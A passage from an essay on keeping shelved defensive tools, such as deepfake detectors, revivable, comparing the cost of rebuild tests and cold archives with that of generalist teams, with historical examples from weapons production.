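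A test every second year may be enough. If it cut yearly spending to $0.45 million and the defence could still be revived in five months, it would be the cheapest choice when delay costs between about $0.33 million and $1.2 million a month. At higher delay costs, the yearly test would be the cheapest, up to the point where the running team becomes cheaper.

### General skills or a narrow tool?

Money spent on preserving one detector might do more good if it paid for generalists who use their skills every day. Suppose the organisation faces ten threats like the one in the example. Ten archives with yearly rebuild tests would cost $8 million a year, while a team of generalists and ten cold archives would cost $5 million. If the generalists could revive any of the tools in three months, they would provide the same protection for $3 million less. They would also do useful work in the meantime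 and could respond to unforeseen threats.

But they might have to revive several tools at once. If ten independent threats each have a 15 per cent chance of arriving in a given year, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least two will arrive that year. AI threats may be more likely than that to arrive together, since one new model could make several kinds of attack easier.

It is also uncertain whether general skill would be enough to revive a shelved defence. Raytheon called back retirees for the Stinger despite having a skilled workforce, and General Dynamics' long experience with shell bodies did not save the Mesquite plant. But several countries developed nuclear weapons in a few years without learning from anyone who had built one. A good machine-learning engineer could probably learn to retrain a deepfake detector from its files, but could not replace a laboratory specialist whose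 defence depends on handling biological samples, because that takes hands-on practice.

The organisation can have its generalists take the rebuild test once for each archive. If they pass, a cold archive and the general team should be enough for that tool, with another test when the threat or the team changes substantially. The money for specialists, overlap and yearly tests can then go to the tools the generalists could not revive.
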